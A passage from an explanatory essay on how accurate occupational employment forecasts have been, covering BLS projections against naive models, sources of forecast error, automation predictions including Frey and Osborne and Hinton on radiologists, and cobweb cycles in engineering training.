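The evaluation also sorts the major groups by speed of growth. BLS had expected six of them to grow faster than average, and 14 did, but most of this apparent miss repeats the error in its projection of overall growth. BLS counted any growth above 8.5 percent as faster than average, a threshold it had set around its overall projection of 6.5 percent. Actual overall growth was 12.9 percent, so a group that grew by 10 percent was counted as faster than average even though it grew more slowly than the economy.

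Comparing shares avoids that problem. For detailed occupations, BLS's summed error was 19.6 points, about 7 percent smaller than the 21.1 points for a naive model that assumes shares stay the same. Half the summed error is the proportion of jobs forecast in the wrong occupation, which was 9.8 percent for BLS and 10.6 percent for the naive model, a difference of about 1.3 million jobs out of 170 million. BLS was closer in 475 occupations (58 percent) and the naive model in 345. In 2012–22, BLS was also closer in 58 percent of occupations, and its summed error was 4 percent smaller than the naive model's.

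The 2012–22 evaluation left out every occupation whose official definition had changed, while the 2014–24 evaluation converted the old categories into the new ones. The totals are therefore not strictly comparable, and the rise from 17.1 to 19.6 does not show that BLS's forecasts got worse.

BLS did better with the 22 major groups, where its error for 2014–24 was 9.6 points, against 11.5 for the naive model. Most of this advantage came from office workers, production workers and healthcare professionals, because BLS anticipated much of the change in their shares of employment. But it did much worse on healthcare support, which includes home health aides. Its forecast of that group's share was off by 0.46 points, compared with 0.02 for the naive model.

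For occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree, BLS's error was 6 percent smaller than the naive model's in 2014–24 and 2 percent smaller in 2012–22. For occupations that require a certificate or diploma below degree level, the naive model did better in both decades. It also did slightly better in 2014–24 for occupations that require a doctoral or professional degree, such as medicine and law, which take the longest to enter. For these occupations, BLS's forecast was no more informative than assuming that their combined share of jobs would not change.

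### How well the projections for 2000 sorted occupations

Stekler and Thomas compared the same kind of error for 2000. On the scale BLS uses now, the summed share error for 338 occupations was 15.3 points, against 16.9 for unchanged shares, so BLS was about 9 percent better. They also looked at whether occupations finished in the order that BLS had projected. They ranked all 338 by projected growth and by actual growth, and divided each ranking into fifths. This part of their table shows where occupations from three of the projected fifths ended up:

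| Projected growth | Fastest fifth | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Slowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest fifth (67 occupations) | 32 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Middle fifth (68) | 12 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Slowest fifth (67) | 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 30 |

If the projections had contained no information, each cell would hold 13 or 14 occupations. The counts for the fifths projected to grow fastest and slowest are far from that. About half of the occupations BLS expected to grow fastest ended up in the fastest fifth, and only six in the slowest. But the middle row is close to what chance would produce, so a projection of average growth was almost no help in predicting where an occupation would end up in the ranking.

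The rank correlation between projected and actual growth was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match perfectly. BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* sorted occupations into six categories, from "declining" to "much faster than average", and found that 151 occupations ended up at least two categories away from their projection. Twelve of these were projected to grow much faster than average but declined, or were projected to decline but grew much faster than average.

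Stekler and Thomas could not test these detailed projections against the trend rule because too many definitions had changed since the 1970s. They did compare the two methods for 174 industries, and the rank correlation was 0.64 for both. BLS's projections correctly included 12 of the 20 fastest-growing industries, and the trend rule's included 13. Stekler and Thomas concluded that BLS's projections were in most cases about as accurate as simple extrapolation.

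### A test over two decades

Maxim Massenkoff, an economist now at the AI company Anthropic, tested a longer record in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?* He compared the outlooks that BLS published from the 1940s to the 1990s, mostly in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, with what happened to each occupation. Employment grew by 57 percent over the following two decades in the third of occupations with the best outlooks and by 12 percent in the third with the worst, according to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the American radio programme The Indicator from Planet Money.

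This difference is large and lasts long enough to matter to a student. An occupation with 100,000 workers would reach 157,000 at the first rate and 112,000 at the second. Individual outlooks could still be poor. In the 1940s, for example, BLS wrote that the decline of telegraph operators would probably not be sharp enough to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs.

Massenkoff then found that extending existing trends would have produced much of this success, and that the official outlook did only a little better in a direct comparison. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) wrote in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study published by Anthropic, that the government's forecasts were right about direction but "added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation of past trends".

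The 57 and 12 percent measure how well the forecasts sort occupations. Occupations that have grown quickly tend to keep growing quickly, so copying the past trend also sorts them fairly well. The comparison with a naive model measures how much the forecasts add to this. The adjustments that BLS's experts make to past trends improve the sorting slightly.

The small gain over unchanged shares in BLS's own evaluations needs a different explanation, because that rule does not sort occupations at all. It gives every occupation the same growth rate. A short calculation shows how a forecast can sort well and still have errors almost as large as the rule's. Suppose that forecast and actual growth rates both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. Compared with giving every occupation the average growth rate, the best use of the forecast reduces the typical miss by

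1 − √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.43 between forecast and actual growth reduces the typical error by about 10 percent. Yet with the same correlation, average growth in the top third of forecasts is almost one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above growth in the bottom third. The gap is so clear because averaging over a third of all occupations removes most of the individual errors. Stekler and Thomas found a correlation of 0.43 and a 9 percent reduction in error. The close match is partly luck, since their error measure, based on occupations' shares of employment, gives more weight to large occupations. But it shows that a correlation of this size is compatible with a small reduction in error.

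Massenkoff's finding that trends predicted well also depends on the period he studied, when occupations mostly grew and shrank slowly. If AI abruptly changes demand for some occupations, neither the trend nor an official projection that starts from it will predict as accurately which will grow and which will shrink.

### Which decisions this accuracy can support

The record supports using forecasts to compare large groups of occupations, or occupations with very different outlooks. A student choosing between a field near the top of the projections and one near the bottom has good reason to take the difference seriously. Forecasts are more reliable for broad groups than for single jobs, so they are more useful to someone whose course leads to several related occupations than to someone training for one.

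The forecasts are much less useful for choosing between two jobs. In the same bell-curve calculation, if a student picks two occupations at random, the one with the better forecast grows faster about 64 percent of the time. A moderate difference in ability or interest could reasonably outweigh that advantage. If the two forecasts are close, the odds are nearer to even. Employment growth is also only part of what a student wants to know. A growing occupation can still have more applicants than jobs, and none of these evaluations covers wage forecasts.

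Some careers advisers already use the projections in this limited way. Marketplace (2024), an American business news programme, reported that the careers centre at Portland State University treats them like general directions on a map. Its director, Greg Flores, recalled that BLS had once ranked cartographers and photogrammetrists, who make maps and take measurements from aerial photographs, among the fastest-growing occupations, but he had not sent many students into that work. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Marketplace that forecasts "stopped working out very well about 50 years ago". But average errors for detailed American occupations were about the same in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, so his doubts would apply equally to the earlier forecasts.

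Setting the number of training places requires far more accuracy than the usual standard, which counts a forecast that is wrong by 10 percent as accurate. In the nurse example from the previous section, the forecast of 199,200 nurses meant training about 1,460 more a year. A 10 percent error in that forecast would be about 20,000 nurses, or 2,000 a year, so the country might need 3,500 more graduates a year, or 500 fewer. The ministry could not be sure whether to expand its nursing schools or shrink them. The average error for detailed American occupations in Hughes's table is twice as large. Forecasts of doctors and other professions with fixed numbers of places have their own record, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

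A ministry can still use such a forecast if it changes the number of training places gradually and revises the forecast often, so that it can correct an error before many students have qualified. A school-leaver who has already chosen a course cannot adjust in this way. For individuals, a ranked list of the fastest-growing jobs is a particularly poor guide, because it suggests precision where single forecasts are least reliable. Of the 20 occupations that BLS expected to grow fastest between 1988 and 2000, only six were among the 20 that actually grew fastest.

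## Why demand forecasts miss

Demand forecasts would miss even if nobody reacted to them. Forecasters misjudge how many jobs the economy will have, which industries will provide them, and how each industry will divide its work among occupations. The fourth source of error is measurement, because statisticians count jobs imperfectly and sometimes redefine an occupation between the forecast and its target year. Evaluators can often separate these four errors.

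### Splitting the error into parts

Suppose the earlier forecast of 199,200 nurses was based on an expected economy of 10 million jobs, with 6 percent in hospitals and 2.6 percent in clinics. Ten years later there are 10.5 million jobs, with 6.4 percent in hospitals and 2.4 percent in clinics. Nurses are 26 percent of hospital workers instead of the forecast 28 percent, and 12 percent of clinic workers, as forecast. Statisticians have also begun to count 3,000 midwives as nurses.

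The evaluator replaces the forecast figures with the actual ones, one kind at a time, and records how the number of nurses changes:

| Step | Nurses | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 199,200 | |
| Correct total employment | 209,160 | +9,960 |
| Correct the industry mix | 218,400 | +9,240 |
| Correct the occupational shares | 204,960 | −13,440 |
| Apply the new definition of a nurse | 207,960 | +3,000 |

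The forecast is only 8,760 nurses, or 4 percent, below the official count, but the separate errors, which partly offset one another, total about four times that number. The size of each error depends slightly on the order in which they are corrected. If the occupational shares were corrected first, their error would be 12,000, because the forecast had fewer hospital workers than the country ended up with.

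Large errors also cancel in real projections. Among the 207 larger occupations, the most accurate BLS projection was for institution and cafeteria cooks. BLS projected that the United States would have 426,000 of them in 1995, which matched the actual number. Fullerton and colleagues then recalculated the projection, using actual figures for one input at a time. With actual employment in each industry and the projected share of each industry's jobs held by these cooks, the projection was off by 22 percent. With actual shares and projected industry employment, it was off by 18 percent.

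Errors can also offset each other in projections of total employment. Carey and Kasunic (1982), in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, found that BLS's projection of total employment for 1980 was only 2.2 percent too low. BLS had underestimated the civilian labour force by 6.4 percent, mainly because more women took jobs than it expected, but it had also assumed 3 percent unemployment when the actual rate was 7.1 percent. Correcting only the unemployment rate would have made the employment projection 6.4 percent too low, while correcting only the labour force would have made it 4.4 percent too high.

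### Which part is usually largest

BLS's evaluators have usually found that the largest source of error is the projected share of each industry's jobs held by each occupation. For 1984–95, the average error weighted by employment was 7.7 percent when only these shares were wrong and 5.6 percent when only the industry figures were wrong. The 5.6 percent is probably too low, because BLS's projection of total employment was itself 5.6 percent too low, and its overprojection of manufacturing jobs should have raised the average further. Still, other evaluations support the ranking. A study of the 1975 projections traced most of the error to the shares, and Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, reached the same conclusion for 2000.

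The main cause differs between occupations, as these results for 1995 show:

| Occupation | Total error | Error from occupational shares alone | Error from industry employment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roustabouts (oilfield labourers) | 190% | 38% | 115% |
| Typists and word processors | 44% | 56% | 8% |
| Computer programmers | 40% | 46% | 3% |
| Electrical and electronic assemblers | 38% | 5% | 43% |
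| College and university faculty | 23% | 5% | 19% |

The oil industry shrank, leaving far fewer roustabouts than BLS had projected. BLS expected fewer college teachers because the population aged 18 to 24 was falling, but a larger proportion of young people enrolled and colleges admitted more older students. It also reasoned that cheaper and more versatile computers would require more programmers, but the same improvements let ordinary users, other computer specialists and software take over many of programmers' tasks. Employment of programmers grew by 27 percent instead of the projected 78 percent.

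Industry forecasts also fail when prices or politics change. BLS expected employment at electric utilities to grow 28 percent between 1984 and 1995, but it fell 9 percent after deregulation. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, by BLS staff, attributes some errors in that later round to the housing bubble and the rise in oil prices.

*Bureau of Labor Statistics Employment Projections*, a 1985 report from the US government's audit office (GAO), seems to contradict BLS's evaluations, but the two measured different things. The report describes simulations in which the projected size of the economy affected projected employment more than occupational shares or any other factor did. Those simulations measured how far the projections move when an assumption changes, while BLS's evaluators measured how wrong each assumption turned out to be. An influential assumption can cause little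 error if the forecaster gets it nearly right.

An industry forecast can miss because it misjudges total employment or the industry's share of it. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 gives 149.1 million projected jobs outside farming and self-employment, against 158.6 million actual ones. In transportation and warehousing, BLS projected 4.8 million jobs and the country had 6.7 million. Raising the projection in proportion to the true total would have added only about 300,000 of the missing 1.9 million jobs. The other 1.6 million came from underestimating the industry's share of employment. In wholesale trade, BLS's projection was almost exact only because it overestimated the industry's share by about 6 percent, which offset its underestimate of total employment.

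An error in total employment shifts most occupations in the same direction, so it does little harm to a student comparing two careers, but a ministry deciding how many nurses to train has to worry about all four sources of error.

### Why occupational shares are hard to forecast

For the 1980 projections, BLS mostly extended past trends in the shares. Carey and Kasunic recalculated the projections with every share held at its 1970 value. The average error for 64 occupations rose only from 22.4 to 22.9 percent, and exactly half of the projections improved. BLS responded by changing a share only when its analysts found a specific reason.

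BLS analysts then changed the shares too little. For the 1995 projections, they called a change of 10 to 20 percent "significant" and anything larger "very significant". They expected word processing to reduce the need for typists, but assumed that most offices already had the equipment and that the decline would not speed up. BLS projected that the number of typists would rise by 3.5 percent, but it fell by 28 percent. Of the 117 occupations that shrank between 1984 and 1995, BLS had projected a decline for only 37. It later raised its guideline for a "very significant" change to 50 percent or more.

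More recent projections have also been cautious. Heppner (2025) estimated that BLS has underestimated the movement of jobs between occupations by a factor of two to three. For example, the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent, against a projected 23 percent. Some of that growth may reflect a change in how workers were counted, because the official classification had no separate category for data scientists until its 2018 version.

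Part of this caution is sensible. A forecaster who knows that a few of twenty occupations will boom, but not which ones, makes the smallest errors by predicting moderate growth for all twenty. In the bell-curve calculation used earlier, the spread of the best forecast equals the actual spread multiplied by r, the correlation between forecast and outcome. With BLS's correlation of 0.43 for 1988–2000, actual growth rates would vary 2.3 times as much as the best possible forecast, which is within Heppner's range. Some occupations are therefore likely to grow or shrink much more than any published projection suggests, even if the forecasters do their work well.

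### Errors in the data

A forecast can appear to miss because of the data used to check it. The economist John Bishop argued that BLS systematically projected too little growth in skilled jobs. Using a household survey, he calculated that professional, technical and managerial jobs supplied 58.3 percent of job growth between 1984 and 1995, while BLS had projected 35.5 percent. Fullerton and colleagues replied that BLS based its projections on a survey of employers, which put the actual figure at 38.5 percent, close to the projection.

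Sampling error adds more uncertainty for small occupations. In the survey BLS used to check its 1980 projections, the standard error for an occupation with 50,000 workers was about 6,700, or 13 percent. This explains only a little of the average miss, which was 28 percent for occupations with fewer than 100,000 workers. Because independent errors combine through their squares, perfect counts would have reduced a typical 28 percent miss to about 26 percent in an occupation with 50,000 workers.

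### The criticisms of Hollister and Blaug

Economists had identified deeper problems with the manpower requirements approach before there were many results to check. Willems summarises the main critics' arguments. These critics included Robinson Hollister, in a 1967 evaluation for the OECD, and the education economist Mark Blaug, in a 1967 article and a 1973 collection of evaluations he edited with Bashir Ahamad.

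Critics objected that forecasts based on fixed occupational shares ignore employers' ability to replace one kind of worker with another. Suppose a plan calls for 10,000 engineers and 20,000 technicians, but only 9,000 engineers are available. If the shares were fixed, output would fall 10 percent short. In practice, firms would offer engineers higher pay, give some of their work to technicians and buy software to do the rest. The country might reach its output target with fewer engineers and more technicians than planned, so the forecasts for both occupations would be wrong.

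Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which employers change the ratio of two kinds of worker when their relative pay changes by 1 percent. The requirements approach in effect sets it to zero. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes many ways employers and workers adapt in the American market for scientists and engineers with doctorates. Employers who cannot find enough engineers may move research abroad, recruit foreigners or accept weaker candidates. When engineers are plentiful, employers may move them into sales or administration, and physicists who could not find jobs in physics have gone into finance. In such cases, the number of people employed in an occupation is a poor measure of how many the economy needed.

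The education level of people in an occupation can also change. In the earlier example, a plan for 50,000 managers led to a requirement for 20,000 graduates, because 40 percent of managers had degrees. If that proportion rises to half, the country will employ 25,000 graduates as managers, even if the forecast of managers was exactly right. Hollister found that this kind of change mattered most in the Mediterranean project.

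Blaug compared the approach with two alternatives that avoid the conversion. Governments could provide places for as many students as want them, or they could compare what each type of education costs with how much it raises earnings and expand the types with the highest returns. The second method doesn't require a forecast of how many engineers will be needed, but planners must still guess whether today's pay differences will last.

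Ahamad and Blaug's criticism was the paradox of manpower planning described earlier, that planning for training requires long-range forecasts, which are the least accurate. Suppose a forecast typically misses by 10 percent after four years. If unexpected changes in each year are independent, the error grows with the square root of time and reaches about 16 percent after ten years. If instead the forecaster has the trend wrong, the error grows in proportion to time and reaches 25 percent over the same period.

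### How later forecasters replied

Some forecasters improved the models. Willems credits the American economist Richard Freeman, and later Borghans and Heijke at Maastricht, with showing how to include substitution. Other forecasters gave up planning and aimed instead for market transparency, as described earlier. Borghans argued in 1993 that labour market information could improve the match between education and jobs without disturbing the market.

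Publishing forecasts as information answers the objection to planning, because nobody has to treat them as fixed requirements. But it doesn't make them more accurate, and students still have to choose years in advance. A government that plans from a wrong forecast pays for the wrong courses, but if it only publishes the forecast, much of the loss falls on the students who relied on it.

Forecasters have also tried to show their uncertainty. BLS published three sets of projections for 1990, based on different assumptions about the economy. Carey and Kasunic explained that people inevitably take a single figure to be more precise than it is. But few people used the alternatives, and for 1996–2006 BLS went back to a single set.

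### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Predictions about technology bypass most of the usual calculation and go straight to which occupations machines could take over. The best known comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstructed how they did it:

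1. Frey and Osborne chose 70 occupations, and a workshop of machine-learning experts helped them judge whether computers could do every task in each one. They labelled 37 as fully automatable.
2. They selected nine job characteristics that they thought made automation difficult, such as originality, negotiation and manual dexterity.
3. A statistical model learned how these characteristics related to the 70 labels, and estimated a probability of automation for 702 occupations.
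4. Frey and Osborne classified every job in an occupation with a probability of at least 0.7 as being at high risk.

Frey and Osborne's estimate of the share of jobs at high risk of automation depends heavily on the probability threshold used to define high risk. Coelli and Borland found that a threshold of 0.5 would put 64 percent of jobs at high risk, and 0.9 only 31 percent. They also found that the model gave higher probabilities to occupations requiring more manual dexterity, although Frey and Osborne had argued that dexterity protects jobs from automation. Other economists used workers' reported tasks to estimate individual risk and put only 9 percent of American jobs at risk. Coelli and Borland thought this lower figure was unreliable too, because its data covered only 39 broad occupational groups.

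They doubted that accounting was an automatable occupation, partly because it requires interpreting financial information, which people then thought AI would struggle to do. Language models now do a good deal of this interpretation, so the objection is weaker today.

Coelli and Borland also compared Frey and Osborne's predictions with employment in 2013–18. Occupations at high risk of automation grew by about 7.4 percent and the others by 10.9 percent, so the predictions did identify occupations that grew more slowly on average. There were exceptions within the high-risk group, such as personal care aides, whose number nearly doubled to over 2 million. But the predictions added no significant information once Coelli and Borland accounted for economists' older classification of jobs by how routine they are and whether they are mental or manual.

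This test came early, because the prediction covered one or two decades. Frey and Osborne had also estimated only what computers would be able to do, and wrote that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Readers who took 47 percent as a forecast of job losses added their own assumptions that employers would automate whatever they could and that nothing else would create work in the same occupations.

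In a 2022 study for BLS, Michael Handel examined a wider set of warnings. He listed the occupations that well-known books and articles used as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI, and compared their growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with BLS's projections to 2029. He found little sign that job losses were accelerating or breaking with earlier trends. His historical figures are stronger evidence than the projections, because BLS's method assumes gradual change. But those figures end before language models came into wide use, so we can learn little from them about the current technology.

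Handel gives several reasons why employment may not fall when a machine takes over a task. Lower prices can increase demand, as when cheaper warehousing encourages more online shopping. Employers can give workers new tasks. Jobs with the same title also vary more than outsiders assume. Some estimates counted 3 million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving lorries, but only 1.7 million drove heavy lorries, and some of those drove cement mixers on local roads.

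### The advice to stop training radiologists

Radiology, the interpretation of medical scans, became the best-known test of such a prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten.

Demand for radiologists grew instead. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more of them than in 2016. American hospitals also offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology that year. A student who entered medical school in 2016 and ignored Hinton would be finishing specialist training about now. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and was wrong about the timing, but not about the direction.

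His prediction about the technology was much better than his advice. AI has become good at many kinds of image analysis, but radiologists also decide which scans patients need, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Suppose a radiologist spends half the day reading scans and AI doubles the reading speed. Each scan then takes 75 percent as much of the radiologist's time as before, so the same staff can handle a third more scans. Hospitals will need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grows by less than that. If AI did all the reading, the number of scans would have to double to keep the same staff busy, and if AI could do the whole job, no increase in scans would keep radiologists employed.

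### How fast expectations about AI move

Many AI forecasters now expect systems that can do nearly whole jobs, and their predicted dates change quickly. The AI Futures Project, a research group, estimates when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, one of its forecasters moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For a student who began a four-year computing degree in autumn 2025 and would graduate in mid-2029, that moved the milestone from after graduation to about a year before it.

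In August the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. The group had tentatively planned to update its forecasts every three months, which would be about 16 times during a four-year degree.

Economists have been more cautious. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI and AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, from a trade publication for personnel managers, gives the economists' median forecasts of labour force participation:

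| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' overall expectation | 61% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is rapid | | 55% |

Labor force participation was 62.6 percent at the time. The median economist saw about a 14 percent chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI exceeds human performance at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists were much less certain about participation in that scenario, and their 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for 2050 were 45.5 and 61 percent.

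The survey ended in February 2026, before the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts that year. The two groups also differ in outlook, and economists might not have changed their forecasts as much in response to the same news. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Even if experts agreed on the date, much of the uncertainty about jobs would therefore remain.

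A change in the estimated probability of rapid AI progress can reverse a job forecast. Suppose an occupation will grow by 10 percent if AI progress is slow and shrink by 40 percent if it is rapid. If rapid progress has a 14 percent chance, the average forecast is 3 percent growth. If the chance is 50 percent, it is a 15 percent decline. The forecast could therefore switch between growth and decline several times while a student completes a degree, even without new evidence about the occupation. In that case, reporting both outcomes with their probabilities is more useful than reporting the average.

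The ranking of occupations may be steadier. Economists in the survey expected clerks and assemblers to do worst up to 2030, and care workers and health professionals to do best, whether or not they assumed rapid progress. The ranking could help someone choose between fields, but it is the economists' opinion and nobody can check it yet.

### What would show whether the current alarm is right

Radiologists kept their jobs because AI could do only part of the work while demand for scans grew. That is no evidence about a system that can do all of it. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare occupations where AI can do most of the tasks with similar ones where it cannot, and check whether employment in the first group departs from its earlier trend. They would also have to measure whether output per worker is growing faster than demand. An occupation shrinks when it does:

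new employment ÷ old employment = (1 + growth in demand) ÷ (1 + growth in output per worker)

If AI doubles each programmer's output, employment falls by a fifth if demand for software grows by 60 percent, but rises by a quarter if demand grows by 150 percent. Alarm about AI job losses would look mistaken if employers had used capable systems widely for several years and employment in the exposed occupations had still followed its earlier path. If adoption had been slow, an unchanged path would show only that the effect had not yet arrived.

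Total employment is slow to show changes in demand for workers. Handel notes that firms may reduce staff by not replacing people who leave, and according to the National Academies, turning points become visible in official data only years later. Hiring of newcomers should change earlier, and it is the figure that matters most to someone about to finish a course.

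## How training delays produce shortages and gluts

A shortage can turn into a surplus without anyone publishing a forecast. When employers cannot find enough engineers, they raise pay, and more students choose engineering. The larger class reaches the job market several years later, whether or not employers still need that many engineers. This is an example of feedback, which is any effect of shortages, wages or forecasts on the choices that determine later shortages. A forecaster who assumes that students will keep making the same choices will miss it.

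Economists call the alternating shortage and glut a cobweb cycle because, on a graph of supply and demand, the path of pay and employment winds around the point where the curves cross, like a spider's web.

### How the cycle works

The National Academy of Engineering's *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* (2018) illustrates the cycle with the creation of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but training one takes about four years, so pay rises and employers complain of shortages. The higher pay attracts more students. When they graduate, pay must fall for employers to hire them all, and people start to talk of a glut. Enrolment then falls, which leads to another shortage four years later.

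Two equations describe this process. The first says that starting pay falls as more graduates arrive:

Wₜ = A − b × Gₜ

W is starting pay, G is the number of graduates, and t counts training periods, so one step is four years for a four-year degree. A is a constant that stands for the strength of demand, and b is the fall in pay for each additional graduate. The second equation says that students choose by looking at pay on the day they enrol, and graduate one period later:

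Gₜ₊₁ = C + d × Wₜ

C is the number who would enrol whatever the pay, and d is the number of additional entrants for each additional unit of pay.

At one class size, which we can call G*, pay attracts exactly as many entrants as there are graduates, and nothing changes. Putting the first equation into the second and subtracting G* from both sides gives

Gₜ₊₁ − G* = −b × d × (Gₜ − G*)

The gap is therefore multiplied by −(b × d) in each training period. The minus sign turns every shortfall into a surplus and every surplus into a shortfall. Whether the gaps shrink depends on the size of b × d.

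Suppose each additional graduate lowers annual starting pay by 4 euros, and each additional euro of pay attracts 0.2 more entrants. If a class is 1,000 graduates too small, pay rises by 4,000 euros and 800 additional students enrol. When they graduate four years later, there is a surplus of 800, pay is 3,200 euros below its balanced level, and 640 too few students enrol. Each gap is 0.8 times the one before, because 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If each euro attracted 0.3 entrants instead, the ratio would be 1.2 and the gaps would grow.

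| Years since the first shortfall | Gap if b × d = 0.8 | Gap if b × d = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 4 | +800 | +1,200 |
| 8 | −640 | −1,440 |
| 12 | +512 | +1,728 |
| 16 | −410 | −2,074 |

The cycle dies out if the product is below 1, repeats forever if it is exactly 1, and grows if it is above 1. No real cycle could keep growing, because colleges run out of places and no class can have fewer than zero students.

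### American engineers, 1948–72

In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, Freeman (1976) tested this account on the American engineering market from 1948 to 1972. His supply equation predicted the number of first-year engineering students from engineers' starting salaries, salaries in other professions, and enrolment in earlier years. His salary equation predicted starting salaries from the number of new graduates, national spending on research and development, and the output of durable goods such as machinery and vehicles.

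Freeman then combined the two equations into one, which predicts that a large graduating class lowers enrolment the following year. This is the central feedback in the cobweb model. He found this effect in the data, and also found that enrolment was higher when R&D spending rose.

Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, rebuilt the data and repeated Freeman's analysis. His results for 1948–72 agreed almost completely with Freeman's, and R&D spending alone accounted for 94 percent of the variation in engineers' starting salaries. He had much less success replicating an earlier version of Freeman's model, which covered 1948–67, and few of those estimates were statistically significant. Syverson thought poor data from just after the war were a likely reason.

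He also extended the model to 1984 and compared its predictions with first-year enrolment from 1950 to 1986. By his figures, the predictions were off by about 6 percent in an average year, while repeating the previous year's enrolment would have been off by about 8 percent. That advantage is modest, given that he had fitted the model to nearly all of the same years and used the actual R&D spending.

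The swings themselves were large:

| Year | First-year engineering students | |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 30,100 | low |
| 1957 | 78,757 | high |
| 1962 | 64,707 | low |
| 1965 | 79,872 | high |
| 1973 | 51,925 | low |
| 1982 | 115,303 | high |

Population growth did not drive the changes in enrolment. Enrolment collapsed in the early 1970s while the number of 18-year-old men was still growing, and Syverson found that no population measure significantly improved the model.

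The timing only partly fits the cobweb model. With a four-year degree, a pure cobweb would bring a peak every eight years. The peaks of 1957 and 1965 are eight years apart, but the next came 17 years later. R&D spending explains much of the difference. The federal government cut it from the mid-1960s, and defence research later pushed it up again. So swings in demand mattered as well as students' delayed reactions. Syverson points out that if demand had kept growing fast enough to absorb each larger class, there need not have been a glut.

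The cycle also depends on how strongly students respond to pay. Freeman reviewed earlier estimates in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply* and put the elasticity of supply to specific professions at about 2 to 3, so a profession that pays 10 percent more attracts 20 to 30 percent more entrants. Near the balanced point, b × d equals this elasticity divided by the elasticity of employers' demand. For the cycle to die out, employers would have to increase their hiring of new graduates by more than 20 to 30 percent when starting pay falls 10 percent. They may well do so, because a firm can often hire a new graduate instead of someone with a few years' experience.

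### Do students look ahead?

Freeman's model assumes that students never learn from past cycles. After two or three, a sensible applicant would notice that high pay attracts many new entrants, who then push pay down. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, argued that students do take this into account. They used data on American engineers from a government household survey, counts of engineering students and graduates, and federal science statistics.

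They changed the model in two ways. First, pay depends on the total number of engineers at work, so one unusual class matters less. If each year's graduates make up 5 percent of all engineers, a class that is 10 percent too small reduces the total by only half a percent. Second, students compare expected earnings over a whole career, with distant years counting for less. If a shortage raises pay by 10 percent for the first four years of a forty-year career, and each year counts 4 percent less than the one before, the value of the career rises by less than 2 percent.

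Ryoo and Rosen then tried assuming that students foresee future pay, extrapolate from past pay, combine the two, or look only at current pay, as in the cobweb model. According to the National Academies, Ryoo and Rosen found that students were forward-looking, which implies milder swings than the cobweb model does. Enrolment was still very sensitive to career prospects. First-year students were less likely to choose engineering when many others were already enrolled in it.

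Much of Freeman's evidence fits both the account in which students react to current pay and the one in which they look ahead. Enrolment falls after a large graduating class whether students react to the low pay it causes or foresee a crowded profession. But when pay is high and the engineering schools are already full, students will enrol under the first account and hold back under the second. Ryoo and Rosen's comparison of assumptions tests this difference more directly than Freeman's equations do, but it shows only that some foresight fits the data reasonably well. Participants at a workshop on their model pointed out that foresight is useful only if it is accurate.

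Ryoo and Rosen also concluded that a government subsidy to train engineers ahead of demand makes sense only if officials know more about the future market than students and employers do.

### Petroleum engineers

Even students who look ahead can graduate into a glut if demand changes after they enrol. Petroleum engineers, who plan and run oil and gas wells, went through this in the 2010s. In 2009 shale gas supplied 14 percent of America's natural gas, and the federal energy statistics agency expected it to supply 45 percent by 2035. Fortune's *Petroleum engineers* (2011) reported that Texas A&M University's graduate programme had almost doubled in five years, to over 200 students, and that programmes near other shale fields had grown as fast or faster. Stephen Holditch, who headed the Texas A&M department, said an industry liaison had urged him to expand when he took the job seven years earlier.

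Pay gave the same signal. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018) compared salaries in the main branches of engineering from 2005 to 2014. Only petroleum engineers saw their earnings rise sharply, and their median salary passed $100,000. Most other engineers saw little growth.

A student who read the Fortune article and enrolled that autumn would have graduated in the spring of 2015. By then the price of oil had fallen by about 40 percent in a year, and it fell further over the following winter. Companies laid off engineers just as students recruited during the boom were graduating, and enrolment then dropped steeply.

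The oil price, not the number of graduates, caused the slump, so this is not a pure cobweb. The training delay made the slump worse by sending the largest classes into the weakest market. Looking further ahead would have helped students only if they had foreseen the fall in the oil price, which the companies recruiting them evidently had not.

### How information can damp the cycle

Borghans argued in *Educational choice and labour market information* (1993) that good information about the future can reduce the swings between shortages and gluts. The cobweb equations show why this is plausible.

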